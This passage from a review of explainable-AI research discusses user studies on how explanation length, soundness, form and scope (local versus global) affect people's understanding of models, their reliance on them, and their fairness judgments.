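Response times don't show what people do while they read. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted the outputs of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. The students had a global explanation, either a diagram of a decision tree or a table of weights.

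With a tree, people started at the top and compared one attribute with one threshold at each step until they reached an answer. With weights, the official method is to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. Some students did this roughly and dropped the terms that looked small. Others remembered only whether each attribute raised or lowered the total, not by how much, and used the bars on the screen to judge whether each attribute's value was high or low.

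Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online, who predicted the network's output with the explanation on the screen in some trials and from memory in others. Making the explanations more complex had no significant effect on accuracy. The trees were two or three questions deep, and the tables had three or six weights. This result is compatible with the alien experiments, where accuracy hardly changed either. The study could have missed a small effect, because it had only about 28 people for each combination of explanation, complexity and dataset.

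How people read may be another reason. A third level can double the number of end points in a tree, but a person who follows one path makes only one more comparison. Someone checking a list of rules may have to scan all of it. People looking at six weights may use only the two or three that seem to matter, which in effect shortens the explanation.

Whether people could see the summary while predicting affected their accuracy more than its complexity did. People given a tree predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom outputs correctly when they could see it and 63.9 per cent from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. People given a table of weights did about as well from memory as with the table in front of them. On wine, they predicted 72.3 per cent correctly from memory, more than people given trees. On mushrooms, the visible tree was much better than the visible weights,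 which gave 65.6 per cent. The mushroom data had less regular patterns, which a tree can describe more easily than a weighted sum.

A long set of exact thresholds is therefore more useful to consult than to learn. If a doctor will read a summary during training and then work without it, a rough statement of whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction may be easier to remember than the precise rules.

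Participants also had to change one attribute of a wine or mushroom so that the network's output would switch. This is harder than the counterfactual simulation described earlier, because they had to find the change themselves. For wine, 43.6 per cent of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees, but there was no significant difference for mushrooms. Both explanations approximated the network, and agreed with it on 90 per cent of the cases in the test. Participants with trees made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past the threshold in the diagram. Such a change fails if the network's real boundary is slightly beyond that threshold. A number that looks exact in a summary can mislead readers in the same way.

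To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of a reader. It chooses among the strategies they had heard from the students by calculating, for each one:

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time

The parameter γ (gamma) represents how much the reader minds spending time. When the simulated reader had seen both kinds of explanation, it usually followed the tree. On wine, the rough impression from the weights was slightly more accurate, but it took 11.1 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the tree. The simulation closely matched people's average accuracy, although that doesn't prove people reasoned this way. The result still suggests that readers may ignore the more informative part of a summary if another part gives them an answer faster.

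### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied whether seeing more of a model helps people use its predictions. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave identical predictions, after rounding, for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference among the four groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

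The weights were numbers on a screen. The groups that could see them also got a short plain-English description of the model with their instructions, but the experiment did not test prose summaries.

After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. This let the researchers separate how well people anticipated the model's predictions from how closely they followed them.

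People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have improved their own estimates, because the model's were more accurate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model valued them far too highly. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not. The additional information increased overreliance, which means following a model when it is wrong.

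The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated the price both before and after they saw the model, and those with visible weights became better at correcting the mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a one-line note that an apartment had an unusual layout. The note explained nothing about the model, but among the people who saw it, the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that the numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

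When the researchers went back to the first two experiments with this in mind, they found that the group with eight visible weights was the worst at predicting the model's outputs, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the least accurate price estimates. These people had the information they needed to calculate the model's outputs exactly, yet they predicted them less accurately than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

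The short explanation of the two-feature model was complete, because that model used only two features. No group saw just two of the larger model's eight weights, although the writer of a summary usually has to decide whether to leave features out in this way. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a summary of an eight-feature model should mention only two of them.

### What completeness and soundness add

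Kulesza and colleagues came closer to that choice in their study of the music recommender by giving some participants incomplete explanations. Besides soundness, they varied completeness by changing which kinds of information the sheets contained. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, completeness was important for building an accurate mental model (a person's beliefs about how the system works).

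Readers also thought the more complete sheets were more worth the effort. They found very unsound sheets more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. An explanation that names a single feature is quick to read, but it soon stops making sense to someone who compares it with the songs they are getting. The study was small and qualitative, so it is better evidence that short explanations can be tiring than of how often they are.

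The results of the alien experiments and the music study are compatible. Extra lines about an alien only gave people more to search through, while the extra sheets in the music study contained information about the recommender that people would otherwise have had to guess.

The time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues isolates soundness, because the explanations looked equally complicated in every group. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign it to class A or class B. The right answer depended on one short stretch of the line, which had a peak for class A and a valley for class B. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways so it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right stretch.

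The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Highlighting on the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell most clearly between 85 and 70 per cent. Below that it could fall little further, since people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. The results therefore don't show that a summary can be 15 per cent wrong without reducing accuracy. A sentence with the wrong threshold can be wrong about every case near the boundary, whereas a slightly misplaced heatmap still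 covers most of the peak.

With fully accurate heatmaps, some people predicted nearly every class and others did no better than chance, a split that the averages don't show. Less accurate heatmaps mainly lowered the top scores, and nobody in the 70 or 55 per cent groups got more than 15 of the 20 right. The group with fully accurate heatmaps was also the only one in which people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted, so readers of a misleading explanation can't rely on their own sense of having understood it.

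Even with the best heatmaps, most people could not describe the pattern. The heatmaps were sound but very incomplete, because they highlighted the relevant part without showing what mattered about it. A sentence such as "the AI chooses class A if the highlighted part is a peak" would have stated the whole rule. The experiment included no such sentence because it tested whether people could work out the rule from the highlighting. Still, it shows that an accurate explanation may convey little if it omits the information the reader needs.

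### Putting the trade-off into numbers

Information theory offers a way to decide when a summary is long enough. Suppose that someone wants to record every output of a model. They could write down all the outputs one by one, or they could write a summary and then list only the outputs that can't be worked out from it. A good summary makes the whole record shorter. The aim is to minimise

L(data | summary) + λ × L(summary)

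L stands for length, usually in bits. L(summary) is the length of the summary, and L(data | summary) is the length of the list the reader still needs once they have the summary. Textbook versions use "model" in place of "summary", but here the summary is the short description and the data are the model's outputs. In the basic form, λ (lambda) is 1. A higher value gives the summary's length more weight, which suits readers who have little time.

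For example, a summary might describe 100 cases, each with two equally likely outputs, so recording each output it leaves open takes one bit. We assume that the rules are always right and take 10 bits each. The best one-rule summary covers 40 cases, and adding a second, third, fourth and fifth rule raises the total to 65, 80, 88 and 92. The table gives the value of the formula for three choices of λ.

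| Rules | Outputs left open | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 | 55 | **75** |
| 3 | 20 | 35 | **50** | 80 |
| 4 | 12 | **32** | 52 | 92 |
| 5 | 8 | 33 | 58 | 108 |

With λ at 1, the best summary has three rules, because a fourth would shorten the list by 8 bits but lengthen the text by 10. A patient reader, with λ at 0.5, should get four rules, and a hurried reader only two. A fifth rule is worth adding only if λ is below 0.4. An unsound rule would do worse than the table indicates, because someone would have to list the cases it gets wrong.

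Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and equate understanding with this kind of compression. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, discuss the philosopher Wilkenfeld's account, on which people understand something better if they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. Queloz and Beckmann think this goes too far. Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws, but a stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, and nobody would have understood the planets any better. On their view, a person who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts are connected, and the short description is a by-product.

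Like the stenographer's shorthand, a summary full of abbreviations and private terms may have a low L(summary) and still be hard to read, as the named concepts in the alien experiments were. The formula also assumes that readers apply every rule correctly. We can relax this assumption by keeping the same five rules but making mistakes more likely with each rule a reader has. A reader with k rules applies them correctly with probability 1 − 0.05k, and otherwise guesses between the two outputs. Readers also guess when no rule covers the case.

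If a rule covers the case and the reader applies the rules correctly, the answer is right. In all other cases it is right half the time. Writing c for coverage and p for the probability of applying the rules correctly, this gives

accuracy = cp + 0.5(1 − cp) = 0.5 + 0.5cp

| Rules | Coverage | Probability of applying them correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 90% | 79.3% |
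| 3 | 80% | 85% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% | **85.2%** |
| 5 | 92% | 75% | 84.5% |

The fifth rule is true and covers four more cases in every hundred, but it makes readers slightly worse at predicting the model. It would have had to cover almost six more to leave their accuracy unchanged. A study that tested only the four-rule and five-rule texts might conclude that completeness is harmful, while one that tested only the first two texts would find that it helps a lot.

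The fall at the end depends on several assumptions, mainly how quickly mistakes build up. The fifth rule would help if each rule added less than about 3.7 percentage points to the chance of a mistake, instead of 5, and even the fourth would do harm if each added more than about 7.1. Narayanan and colleagues found a loss of at most 1.7 points of accuracy per line, which corresponds to 3.4 points on this scale because half of all guesses are right. The fifth rule would therefore probably have helped their careful and well-screened readers slightly.

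The result also depends on two assumptions in the example. The first is that a confused reader guesses, but someone who confidently applies the wrong rule may give the wrong answer every time. The second is that a long list causes mistakes even on cases that the first rule settles. That is plausible for people who read the whole text and try to remember it, but someone who goes down a printed list and stops at the first rule that applies would never reach the later ones. The next table compares these possibilities.

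| Rules | Mistakes lead to guesses | Mistakes lead to wrong answers | Reader stops at the first rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| 3 | 84.0% | **78.0%** | 86.6% |
| 4 | **85.2%** | 76.4% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 73.0% | **91.3%** |

If readers stop early, their chance of a mistake depends only on how far down the list they have to go, so extra rules never hurt. This favours putting the rules that cover the most cases first and letting readers keep the text in front of them. But if confused readers give wrong answers, three rules are enough.

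The result depends little on the assumption that readers guess evenly on uncovered cases. If one output is much more common, readers can do better by always choosing it, and adding rules helps less. Four rules are still best, as long as confused readers fall back on the same choice. A true default, such as the implied "low risk" in the heart-disease rules, would change the result because it would settle all 100 cases, and the writer could stop adding rules much earlier.

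None of these figures includes the reader's time. The fourth rule raises accuracy by 1.2 points in the original example. Readers in the first alien experiment took 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per line, and at that rate the rule adds about a third of a point for each additional second spent on a case. An auditor checking a few decisions would probably accept the extra time, but a loan officer with a hundred applications would spend about six more minutes to get about one more of them right.

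## Experiments that compare local with global summaries

Most of the experiments described so far kept the scope of an explanation fixed and varied its length, form or accuracy. A few compared local with global explanations, and their results seem to conflict. Local explanations helped people name a model's features in one experiment and recognise unfair predictions in another, but in a third people were happier with global explanations and trusted them more. The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things and defined "global" differently.

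### Naming the features the model used

Sivaprasad and colleagues tested their heart-disease texts on 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and excluded one for rushing. Of the other 49, about four in five were aged 18 to 30 and most were not native English speakers, so they were not typical heart patients.

Each participant saw five patients, each with the model's prediction and a different explanation. One explanation was a bulleted list of the features with positive SHAP scores. The other four were an easy and a hard local text, and an easy and a hard global text. The easy texts came from trees with six leaves and the hard ones from trees with nine or ten. The hard texts, unlike the easy ones, also used "even if" for conditions that seemed to contradict the prediction.

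For each patient, participants first read the medical details and ticked the features they thought would help the AI system reach its decision. The list had 11 features, including age, smoking, blood pressure and four measures of blood fats. On the next page they saw the prediction and the explanation, ticked the features again and rated the explanation.

The researchers calculated two scores from the ticks:

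change in beliefs = d(U, V) ÷ 11

error = d(V, C) ÷ 11

U is the set of features ticked before the explanation, V the set ticked after it, and C the correct set. The Hamming distance, d, counts the features on which two sets differ. If C has four features and a participant ticks three of them plus one that doesn't belong, the error is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18.

The ratings in the table run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

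| | SHAP list | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in naming features | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Change in beliefs | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Rating: I understand why the AI made this prediction | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Rating: I understand how it would treat another patient | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
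| Rating: the explanation is too wordy | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Participants were wrong about fewer than one of the 11 features on average after reading the easy local text, and about more than three after the hard global text. Global texts led to significantly more errors than local ones at both levels of difficulty, and hard texts to more errors than easy ones at both scopes.

The change in beliefs is a weaker measure of understanding, because a change towards the wrong features counts as much as a change towards the right ones. The change in beliefs was largest for the SHAP list, but everyone saw that list first, before they had learned anything about how such models work.

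### Two different answer keys

Participants made fewer errors with the local texts, but this may not mean they understood them better, because the researchers marked the answers for the two scopes differently. They asked participants which features had influenced the prediction for a particular patient. For a local text, they counted the features in the text as the correct answer, while for a global text they counted every feature in the tree, including features that had not affected that patient's prediction.

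Mr Bender's tree illustrates the problem. His path uses smoking, cholesterol, BMI and alcohol, and the tree also uses HDL cholesterol for other patients. Someone who names exactly the four features on his path has answered the question perfectly, leaving aside age and sex, which the program puts in a header. That answer has an error of 0 with the local text but 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, with the global text, because it omits HDL. The last line of the global text even encourages this omission by directing the reader to the one rule that applies to Mr Bender.

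A longer answer key also gives people more chances to leave something out. Sivaprasad and colleagues list the errors by feature, so the next table can correct for this. It divides the number of omissions by the number of chances to make one (correct features times 49 participants). The researchers do not state how many features were on each key, so the table counts only those that at least one participant missed.

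| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients used to fit the tree | 116 women aged 70–79 | 163 men aged 60–70 | 382 women aged 60–84 | 108 men aged 65–70 |
| Correct features | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Features wrongly ticked | 6 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Correct features omitted | 32 | 66 | 85 | 139 |
| Omissions as a share of opportunities | 16% | 27% | 25% | 41% |

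Most errors were omissions. In the original scores, readers' error was more than twice as high with global texts as with local ones at each level of difficulty. After the correction, the omission rate was only about one and a half times as high, and people did about as well with the easy global text as with the hard local one. The correction doesn't remove the mismatch between the question and the answer key, which could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

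The study in the first row of the table also used a different tree for each text, each fitted to a different group of patients, so the features and thresholds varied along with the scope. A cleaner comparison would have given some participants the local text and others the global text for the same tree and the same patient.

The answer keys also included gender, because the header of the text mentioned it. But the researchers had fitted each tree either to men or to women, so gender could not have affected any prediction. Participants often left it out, and this accounted for about a fifth of all omissions. Without gender, the four shares become 16, 27, 21 and 39 per cent.

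### The trouble with "even if"

When a hard text mentioned a feature after the words "even if", about half or more of the participants left that feature out of their answer. This happened with both local and global texts, and Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the wording is ambiguous.

In ordinary English, "the match will go ahead even if it rains" means that rain makes no difference. A participant who reads Mr Bender's text the same way will tick BMI and alcohol but not smoking or cholesterol. That is a good answer, since those two conditions alone were enough for his prediction. It still has an error of 0.18, because the answer key contains every feature on the path. In other rules the condition after "even if" is essential, so leaving it out is a misunderstanding, but the score does not distinguish this from a harmless omission.

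The researchers also blame the medical vocabulary, because the trees used several cholesterol measures and some participants ticked the wrong one. But this confusion explains only some of the errors. After the easy global text, 37 of the 49 participants missed HDL cholesterol. Only eight people wrongly ticked total cholesterol and six ticked the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, so at least 23 missed HDL without ticking either of those. They may have overlooked it or decided it was irrelevant to the patient.

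### Feeling informed

Participants rated their own understanding about equally for local and global summaries. Similar ratings are unsurprising for the statement about this prediction, because both texts gave the reason for the prediction. The global text also included other rules, which is probably why people found it wordier.

The other statement was "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient". Participants rated the local texts 0.71 and 0.67 and the global texts 0.72 and 0.74, on a scale where 0.75 means "agree". The SHAP list got 0.66, although it contained no thresholds and concerned only one patient. The global texts should have had a large advantage, because a local text can settle the prediction for another patient only if that patient meets the same conditions. Many participants therefore seem to have felt that they understood more than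 the text could have taught them. With 49 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between local and global texts, but the local ratings are high in any case.

The averages also hide differences between people. Sivaprasad and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar cases, to sort participants by their ratings and scores:

- Eleven people strongly preferred local texts and rated them as more complete and easier to understand.
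- Twenty-two gave global texts the highest ratings but distinguished less sharply between the explanations.
- Sixteen strongly preferred global texts but criticised how they were written. They made fewer errors with them than the group of 22.

All three groups made more errors with global texts than with local ones. Based on these groups, the researchers write that most participants preferred global explanations. The overall ratings don't support so strong a claim, because they showed no significant difference. The algorithm also used the ratings to form the groups, so it was bound to find groups with different ratings. A new sample might divide differently. The researchers compared the groups by sex, employment, student status, native language and ethnicity, found no clear pattern, and suggest that people differ in cognitive style.

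*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) shows a clearer preference for global explanations. The study used a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its explanations were lists of words and if-then rules, not prose. The 42 participants rated four explanations for satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most. The paper classes anchors, the rules with a stated range that Ribeiro and colleagues developed, as "cohort" explanations, a scope between local and global.

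| Explanation | Scope according to the researchers | Average satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from a weighted sum (logistic regression) | Global | 3.04 | 27 people |
| Rules from a decision tree | Global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchor | Cohort | 2.62 | 1 |
| Word list from LIME | Local | 2.55 | 2 |

Cesarini and colleagues think that people liked the global explanations because they matched common sense. A list for the whole model tends to contain words that obviously belong in a film review, but the words that influence a single prediction may be rare or odd. One participant said they trusted the decision tree because the words were "really related to the movie".

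A sensible-looking list may describe the model poorly. Both global explanations came from simpler models that imitated the classifier. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the weighted sum agreed with the classifier on 99 per cent of reviews and the decision tree on only 76 per cent, yet people were almost equally satisfied with the two. The researchers considered testing whether people understood the classifier but did not, because they decided that understanding depended too much on context to compare across methods.

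### Recognising an unfair prediction

Some readers want to know whether a model treated one person fairly. Dodge, Liao and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Models* (2019). They asked 160 crowdworkers to read explanations of predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend and to judge how fair the predictions were.

Two of the four explanation styles were global. One listed how each feature counted for or against a defendant across the whole model, and the other gave reoffending rates for different groups in the training data. The two local styles concerned the defendant in question. One stated which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction, and the other described whether similar people in the data had reoffended.

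The local styles were better at exposing unfairness in particular cases, such as a prediction that would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Global information is not enough for this, as with the loan officer described by Nofshin and colleagues. A global list can show that a model uses race, but not whether race changed the prediction for a particular defendant.

The global list of influences prompted more comments about how the model reached its predictions. People seem to have treated it as an account of how the model works, which is relevant to whether the process is fair. For example, someone who objects to any use of race in sentencing needs to know only that the model uses it. Dodge and colleagues found that people's existing views about algorithms and their criteria for fairness affected how they reacted to each style of explanation.

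The styles differed in how directly they revealed unfairness, as well as in scope. A sentence stating that a different race would have reversed the prediction and a description of similar defendants are both local, but the first makes the unfairness almost explicit, while the second leaves readers to find it themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people need information about a case to judge it, but weaker evidence that any local text would be enough.

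### Deciding with the model's help

People often read explanations while making their own decisions, and researchers can measure whether the explanations make those decisions faster or better. Cesarini and colleagues asked participants to label film reviews as positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without, and treated shorter response times as a sign that an explanation was useful.

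Rules saved more time than word lists. Anchors saved the most time but were among the least satisfying explanations. Word lists generally slowed people down, although the local list shortened some of the longer response times.

However, the rules also told participants which label to choose, so someone could answer quickly by copying the label without reading the review or the rest of the rule. The researchers do not report how many answers were correct, so the times can't show whether people also made better decisions.

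Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked at the quality of decisions. They reanalysed data from 242 people in two of their own experiments, in which an AI system advised people deciding whether to approve loans or accept job applicants. The interface showed the system's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. They compared a "local" condition, which gave the contribution of each feature, with a "model-centric" one, which was meant to describe the model more generally.

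When the recommendation was right, people with local explanations made more correct decisions, with an odds ratio of 1.46. The odds of a correct decision are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, so a ratio of 1.46 means that the odds were 46 per cent higher. It does not mean that people were right 46 per cent more often. The regression coefficients imply the following percentages of correct decisions:

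| Confidence of the AI system | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Accuracy was about 8 or 9 percentage points higher with local explanations than with global ones, more than the 6 per cent that Cau and Spano mention in their text. The system's confidence had a much larger effect. High confidence raised accuracy by over 20 points with either type of explanation.

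These figures cover only cases in which the AI system was right, so a correct decision was one that agreed with it. An explanation that made people more willing to accept any recommendation would have produced the same result. We also need results from cases in which the system was wrong to find out whether local explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Need for cognition and overreliance

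Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions in which the system was wrong and had low confidence. Participants rated themselves on six statements measuring need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers split them at the median score into low and high groups.

Among people with low need for cognition, those given local explanations were less likely to copy the wrong recommendation than those given model-centric ones. The reverse was true among people with high need for cognition. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that concrete details may help people who would otherwise follow the system without much thought, while people who think harder may use the same details to convince themselves that a bad recommendation is right.

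The size of the effect is uncertain, because the percentages in the text don't match those implied by the regression table.

| Participants who copied the wrong recommendation | Model-centric | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, text | 28% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition, regression table | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, text | 17% | 24% |
| High need for cognition, regression table | 67% | 80% |

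The figures in the text and the table show the same pattern, but at very different levels. Most people resisted the bad advice according to the text, but most followed it according to the table. The table uses the hiring experiment as its baseline, so the figures in the text may be for the loan experiment or some kind of average, but Cau and Spano do not explain the difference.

The result also rests on little data. The p-value for the opposite effects was 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The loan data come from *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which everyone judged the same eight applications in the main session. Only one application had both a wrong recommendation and low confidence. The loan experiment's contribution to the finding therefore depends on how people reacted to one applicant, whose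 details may have made the recommendation unusually easy or hard to doubt.

The reanalysis may have swapped the numbers of participants in the two experiments. It lists 146 people from the loan experiment and 96 from the hiring experiment. But the loan experiment spread 288 people evenly over six conditions, which gives about 96 for the two conditions in the reanalysis. The number of loan decisions in the first analysis also fits about 96 people. The system was right about five of the eight applications, so 96 people would have made 480 decisions on those five, close to the 472 in the analysis.

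Other results give little support for choosing an explanation by the reader's need for cognition. In the original loan experiment, Cau and Spano found no significant difference between the low and high groups in accuracy or cognitive load. Both groups ranked the explanation second in importance, after the applicant's details and ahead of the system's prediction and confidence, although Cau and Spano had expected the low group to pay the least attention to explanations. Dodge and colleagues also found that need for cognition made no difference to fairness judgments.

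In the hiring experiment in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people with higher need for cognition were more confident, though not necessarily more often right.

Cau and Spano nevertheless suggest that designers might emphasise local explanations for people with low need for cognition, and withhold or reword them for others when the system is unsure. A bank that did this would give its staff different information based on a six-item questionnaire, and would need much stronger evidence than 133 decisions to justify doing so.

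### What counted as global

Both groups in the loan experiment saw local explanations, in this report's terms, so the experiment did not compare local with global explanations. One group saw a bar chart of feature contributions. The other saw a "model-centric" explanation, which was an anchor, a rule computed for the applicant on the screen and displayed as a table of conditions with its precision and coverage. An anchor also applies to other applicants who meet the same conditions, but it gives no information about applicants who don't.

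The hiring experiment is also a doubtful comparison. Cau and Spano describe its second condition as a global explanation, made up of rule sets or descriptions of the model's behaviour. But their research group's announcement, *Paper Accepted at IUI 2025* (CG3HCI, 2025), lists the experiment's four explanation types as "Local Model-Centric", "Global Data-Centric", "Local/Global Model-Centric" and hybrid. None of these describes only the model's overall behaviour. If the reanalysis used the third type, it compared a local explanation with one that combined local and global information.

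Participants in the hiring experiment also had to request explanations, so some people in each group may have decided without opening one, which would make any effect of scope harder to detect. CG3HCI reports that the original analysis found no significant differences between the four types in accuracy or overreliance. The original loan analysis likewise found no significant advantage in accuracy for feature contributions. It used a stricter threshold of 0.01, which neither the odds ratio of 1.46 (p = 0.03) nor the result on need for cognition would have met.

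The odds ratio is therefore better evidence about the form of an explanation than about its scope. Feature contributions may have done more than rules to help people accept good advice, perhaps because a bar chart shows every fact about the applicant, while an anchor may mention only two or three.

Researchers have classified anchors in three different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues presented them as explanations of single predictions, Cesarini and colleagues as cohort explanations, and Cau and Spano as model-centric ones. A review that relied on these labels could count results for the same kind of rule as evidence for local explanations in one study and against them in another.

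### Why the results differ

Even with consistent labels, the experiments' results could differ, because an explanation can help with one task and not another. Global word lists can satisfy people by containing familiar words, even if they don't help anyone label a review. A sentence about race can reveal an unfair prediction without teaching the reader much about the model. A person who knows exactly how a loan model works may still approve the wrong applicant, because they can understand why the model made a recommendation without knowing whether the applicant will repay.

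Nearly all the tasks also concerned a single case. Participants had to judge what influenced one patient's prediction, whether one defendant was treated fairly, whether one review was positive or whether one applicant should get a loan. Local explanations are designed to answer questions like these. In a global text, most of the rules are irrelevant to the case, and the reader has to find the one that applies.

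None of the participants in these experiments had to predict the model's output for new cases after reading an explanation, although a global text should help most with this task. Those in the heart-disease study only rated how well they could do it.

The 100 imaginary patients introduced earlier for Mr Bender's tree give an idea of how much such a test could change the picture. Mr Bender's local text, with its four conditions, settles the prediction for only five of them. What readers do about the other 95 depends on what they assume:

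- If they guess evenly between high and low risk, they will be right about 52 or 53 patients in total.
- If they conclude that the model predicts a high risk for everyone, they will be right about 61.
- If they conclude that it predicts a high risk only for patients like Mr Bender, they will be right about 44.

The global text determines all 100 predictions, so a reader who applied it perfectly would get every one right. A reader misled by "even if" in the third rule would still get 90. Real readers would sometimes lose track of the rules, but if they guessed whenever that happened, they would have to get lost on more than 78 of the 100 patients to do worse than the best of the three local readers.

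## What readers wrongly infer beyond what the text covers

Mr Bender's local text gives heavy drinking as one reason for his high-risk prediction, so a reader could easily make the mistake of thinking that the model uses alcohol for everyone. The tree that Sivaprasad and colleagues fitted uses alcohol only for patients who are not heavy smokers, do not have high cholesterol and have an unhealthy BMI. Only 30 of the 100 imaginary patients introduced earlier meet those conditions. For the other 70, how much they drink does not change the prediction.

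The text contains no false statement, and no claim about other patients. The reader adds that claim, often without noticing.

### From one patient to the whole model

Readers could draw several conclusions by generalising from Mr Bender, some much further from the truth than others. In this table, "heavy drinkers" are patients who drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day.

| Conclusion | Patients it is about | Patients for whom it is true |
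|---|---|---|
| Alcohol can change the prediction | All 100 | 30 |
| Heavy drinkers get a high-risk prediction | 26 heavy drinkers | 22 |
| Everyone else gets a low-risk prediction | 74 others | 35 |
| Heavy drinkers with a high-risk prediction would get a low-risk one if they drank less | 22 heavy drinkers | 5 |

The second conclusion is usually right, but mostly by luck. Of the 22 heavy drinkers with a high-risk prediction, 17 have it because of smoking or cholesterol. A reader with this belief would do well on a forward simulation test that included mainly heavy drinkers, but a counterfactual question about drinking less would reveal the mistake.

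Someone who combined the second and third conclusions would predict 57 of the 100 outputs correctly, fewer than the 61 they would get by answering "high risk" every time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things. Their participants rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain how these things worked. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, such as the capital of a country, perhaps because people can easily check whether they know them. It is harder to tell what a complete explanation of a crossbow would include.

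Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that local explanations produce the same illusion. People may form a general impression from a few explained cases and later remember only that impression. They may also think they know how a model works because they can name its features and have seen what each one did in some predictions. But features can combine differently in other cases, as alcohol does in Mr Bender's tree.

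The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were private lenders on a website and to work out how a model behaved. The model used 100 decision trees and seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked facts that raised the risk above the average of 32 per cent, blue cells marked facts that lowered it, and SHAP scores set the strength of the colour. Participants could also load more requests or make up their own and see the prediction. They therefore had many local explanations, but no prose and no global summary.

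Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowdworkers with university degrees took part alone. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also knew how individual values affected the result and how features interacted.

| When participants gave the rating | With a moderator | Alone |
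|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowdworkers lowered their rating of their own understanding by at least one point. On average, the crowdworkers ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanations.

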